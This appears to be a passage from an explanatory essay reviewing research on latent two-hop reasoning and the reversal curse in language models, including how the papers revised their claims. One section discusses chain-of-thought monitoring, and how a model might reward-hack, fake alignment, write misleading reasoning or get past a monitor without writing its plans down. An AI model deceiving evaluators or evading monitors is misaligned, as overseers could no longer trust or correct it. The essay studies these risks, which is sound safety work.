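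Brauer and colleagues saw a similar failure when DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them. They could read both numbers from the model's internal states at the filler positions whether its answer was right or wrong, but they could read the sum only when the answer was right. So when the model answered wrongly, it had recalled both facts but failed to combine them, which is the compositionality gap.

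They also checked that the model was using these internal values. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and copied the internal states at the filler positions from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model gave that answer only 13% of the time, so it must also have been drawing on information from elsewhere in the prompt.

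### How much do the rising scores count against the original claim?

Balesni and colleagues originally concluded that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning". This is false if it means that models can't do it at all, as the 80% on questions with a country in the middle and the semi-synthetic result each show. If it means that models can't do it reliably for every kind of fact, the claim was fair for the models of 2024, and the 5% on questions about years supports it. But even this weaker claim is becoming less true, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra can chain facts that have little in common.

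The weak form has held up better. Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions when it could reason first, far more than any model Greenblatt tested answered immediately. Even Astra usually failed on Subramani's longest chains, although Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer one in under two minutes.

Tests on natural facts don't settle the claim about separate-document training, because they don't control how the model learned those facts. A model may have seen the atomic numbers of the elements thousands of times during pretraining, in many contexts, including some where it had to work out the element before it could predict the next word. By contrast, Hay's birthplace appeared in 30 wordings of one question. A model could get steadily better at using well-practised facts as second steps and still be unable to use one it had just learned.

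To find out, someone would have to teach a recent model about the 693 couples and ask it where Russ's spouse was born. GPT-6 Astra would be an especially interesting model to test if it is looped.

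## Why did the authors drop the name "two-hop curse"?

Balesni and colleagues almost certainly dropped the name because it implied that models can't combine facts they have learned separately, and a new experiment contradicted that. Llama 3 8B failed when both facts were new, but it answered about 20% of the questions when one fact was new and the other came from pretraining. The original result still stands, but it applies to a much narrower situation than the name suggested.

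The paper came out in November 2024 with the subtitle "LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C". The authors first added a warning about contradictory evidence, then replaced the paper in September 2025 with a revised version, *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*.

### What changed and what stayed the same

| | November 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining facts without a chain of thought | Models "lack a general capability" | Models are "undeniably capable" |
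| Facts seen together in training or in the prompt | The only facts that models can combine | Easier to combine than other facts |
| Questions about real-world facts | Failures support the general claim | Successes may come from memorization |
| Main conclusion | Models have a basic limitation | A test's design can hide an ability or make one appear |

The semi-synthetic test forced the changes in the first two rows. The first version already reported the successes with facts in one document or one prompt, so those successes can't explain the changes.

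The authors changed their view of the real-world questions, although the results had not reversed. In 2024 they stressed that models failed completely in over half of the question categories. After they gave up the general claim, the successes in the other categories mattered more, and they warned that researchers could mistake memorized answers for reasoning. None of the revised paper's four main findings comes from this test.

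The other observations stayed the same. Models still scored at chance when they had to combine two new facts from separate documents, and neither attempt to fix this had worked.

Other evidence against the general claim was available early. Yang and colleagues reported 80% success on questions with a country as the bridge entity in the same month that the two-hop paper appeared. There was also a hint in an earlier study that Balesni and colleagues had all worked on. A member of Berglund's team described it in the 2023 discussion of the reversal curse. In that study, a model answered in German after apparently combining facts from two separate fine-tuning documents. The model did this without a chain of thought, and only when the training data included at least ten paraphrases of each fact. Balesni and colleagues later described the study's evidence for two-hop reasoning as inconclusive. If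 the model did combine the facts, even the narrower finding about two new facts has exceptions.

### A new claim that was also too broad

The revised paper's fourth finding is that models can combine two separately learned facts if either one comes from pretraining. This goes further than the experiment, in which the fact from pretraining always came second. For example, the models learned Nadia's favourite programming language during the experiment, but had learned who created it in pretraining.

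A member of Johnston's team raised this in the comments on *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning* and asked whether the authors had tried a new second fact. They had not, but one author pointed to the experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which models did worse when the new fact came second. It would be more accurate to say that models can sometimes combine a new first fact with an old second one, but are worse at using a new second fact.

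The commenter also doubted that models could flexibly combine many of the rarer facts they know, because making a fact usable this way seems to take extra storage. The author agreed that latent two-hop reasoning is unreliable and had not meant to suggest that it "just works", so "undeniably capable" means only that models can do it some of the time.

The revised abstract left open how the ability changes with model size. The later scores in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* show that newer models are much better, but not how much of the improvement comes from size, because the companies don't publish the sizes of these models.

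### Why a failure would have been reassuring

The authors cared about two-hop questions because of what they might show about oversight. People can check a model's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way its developers did not intend) or deceptive alignment (pretending to share its developers' goals). But this works only if the model does the relevant reasoning in writing. A complete failure on two-hop questions would have supported an argument like this:

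1. A model can't combine even two facts without writing out the intermediate step.
2. Deceiving an evaluator or exploiting a flawed reward takes at least that much reasoning.
3. A model that does either must therefore write some of its reasoning down.
4. Someone who reads the chain of thought can therefore catch it.

The semi-synthetic result undermines the first step. A score of 20% is poor, but the argument needs models to fail almost every time.

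The second step is weak even if the first is true. To answer a two-hop question about trivia, a model must retrieve two facts from its weights, one after the other. A model working out how to fool an evaluator may find most of what it needs in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues add that a model might hold the remaining facts in a more accessible form than trivia. A model's failure to work out where Russ's spouse was born would then be weak evidence that it couldn't plan a deception without writing anything down.

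The last step has a separate problem that no two-hop experiment could solve. The authors cite research showing that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect what led a model to its answer. A model could need to write down its reasoning and still write it in a way that misleads the reader.

They therefore recommend that, instead of relying on two-hop questions, researchers test agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In one test, an agent attempts harmful tasks without a chain of thought, to see whether it needs written reasoning for them. In another, an agent works with a chain of thought while a second model monitors it, to see whether the monitor detects misbehaviour. Neither test can replace the other, because an agent could need its chain of thought and still get past the monitor.

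### Did the authors draw too broad a lesson?

A reader of the post agreed that tests on agents are useful but thought the authors were giving up on basic experiments too quickly. The reader most valued results showing that language models learn from data differently from people, because they reveal where it is wrong to think of a model as a weaker human. The reader had learned more from the reversal curse than from a Google DeepMind paper on monitoring chains of thought, and thought other results like it might still be found, even though the two-hop experiments had turned out messier.

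One of the authors called this fair and said they might have "over-updated a bit" after unexpected results. They had expected something like the reversal curse. The author still hesitated to draw conclusions about monitoring agents, because the experiments used simple questions and models that were not the most advanced, and the authors had no clean explanation for the results.

Later research supports the reader. Experiments on small transformers traced much of the failure to the upper layers, which often haven't learned the second fact, and found that passing information through the same layers twice can largely fix this. This suggests that a change in architecture could make models less dependent on written reasoning, which a monitoring test on current agents wouldn't reveal. But the authors' caution was reasonable in 2025, when they didn't know why the same model passed one test and failed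 the other.

### Why the reversal curse kept its name

Berglund and colleagues revised their paper too, but less drastically. In September 2023, *The Reversal Curse* opened with the example of Olaf Scholz and described the result as a failure of logical deduction. The version published in 2024 opened with Valentina Tereshkova instead and dropped the phrase about deduction. The authors also added to the abstract that models can reverse a fact in the prompt. They kept the name "reversal curse" and the claim that the right answer is no more likely than a random name.

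In the discussion of the paper, the authors conceded that Tom Cruise's mother was a poor example and that they could have explained their training format more clearly. Neither point affected the experiment with invented celebrities.

A reader raised a harder challenge by suggesting that the training text be reversed. One of the Berglund paper's authors agreed that this would probably work, but defined the reversal curse as a failure to infer "B → A" from training on "A → B". The author explained that the paper's description of attempts to help models generalize covered only those in which no document put B before A. Reversed text does put B before A, so its success would not be a counterexample under this definition.

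The first version of the abstract already claimed only that a model "will not automatically generalize" to the reverse direction, so this is not a convenient redefinition. The identity bridge is a bigger problem for the claim, because it worked without any training sentence that put B before A. But the model needed extra sentences designed to connect the names, so "automatically" still seems right.

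The original two-hop claim was that models lack a general capability, so one model showing the ability under any conditions would undermine it, whereas the reversal curse claim covers only models trained in a particular way and can be true even if other training works.

A critic also questioned whether the reversal curse matters, arguing that if a system falls short of an ideal standard but does no worse at any real task, the standard may be wrong. Language models had become useful without treating "A is B" and "B is A" as equivalent, so perhaps learning the equivalence wasn't worth the effort. One of the authors agreed that it might not be, and had said elsewhere in the discussion that the failure was probably not a big deal in practice, since many facts appear in both orders. But the author said scientific research might be an exception, because important facts may be too new or too neglected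 to be well represented in training text. The objection is a good reason not to exaggerate the finding, but doesn't make it false.

### What a failed test can establish

How much a failure counts against an ability depends on how often a model that *has* the ability would fail the same test. Let $N$ mean that the model lacks the ability, and let $q$ be the probability that a model with the ability would fail anyway. If a model without it always fails, Bayes' rule gives

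$$P(N \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(N)}{P(N) + q\,[1 - P(N)]}$$

Suppose we at first think the two possibilities are equally likely. If $q$ is 5%, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to about 95%. If $q$ is 80%, the probability rises only to about 56%.

Controls make a negative result stronger by reducing $q$. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, the controls made it unlikely that the models failed because they lacked the facts or because the question format was unfamiliar. But the controls couldn't show whether the models had stored the facts in a form they could use without writing anything down. The semi-synthetic test then suggested that $q$ was high, since Llama 3 8B had some ability to combine facts but still failed with two new facts.

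Chance differences between training runs can also increase $q$. Johnston and colleagues found that, even with a chain of thought, their small models' ability to handle some kinds of new question varied between training runs with no clear pattern. A failure that appears in only a few runs might therefore disappear in the next.

The choice of training data also matters. About six months after the post on *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, one reader reported an informal experiment with a matching game. Each set contained items such as a country, a colour, a number and an animal. The model was trained on some of the links between them and had to supply the rest. A small pretrained model from the Pythia family learned to match six kinds of item after training on 12 of the 30 possible one-way links. Gemma 3 1B failed, though the reader had trained it with a method that adjusts only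 a small set of added weights. The reader gave no accuracy figures, but the result fits the authors' suggestion that a bridge entity may need to appear in several facts before a model can use it to connect them.

A negative result can be convincing when researchers vary the conditions widely and keep the conclusion narrow. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, Allen-Zhu reported a negative result for two-hop questions with both facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights on up to a trillion tokens, then gave them seven short sentences. Three stated people's birth years, three stated that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for a birth year that could be found only by following one of these links. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better. Changing the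 network design, the wording, the answer format or the kind of fact did not make the models reliable.

This is good evidence about models of that size with that amount of general-purpose training. It doesn't apply to the strongest models, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop question correctly when Greenblatt put the necessary facts in its prompt and repeated them. The largest training runs showed a first sign of two-hop reasoning, and Allen-Zhu concluded that ordinary pretraining can begin to develop it, but only at considerable scale and with very good training text.
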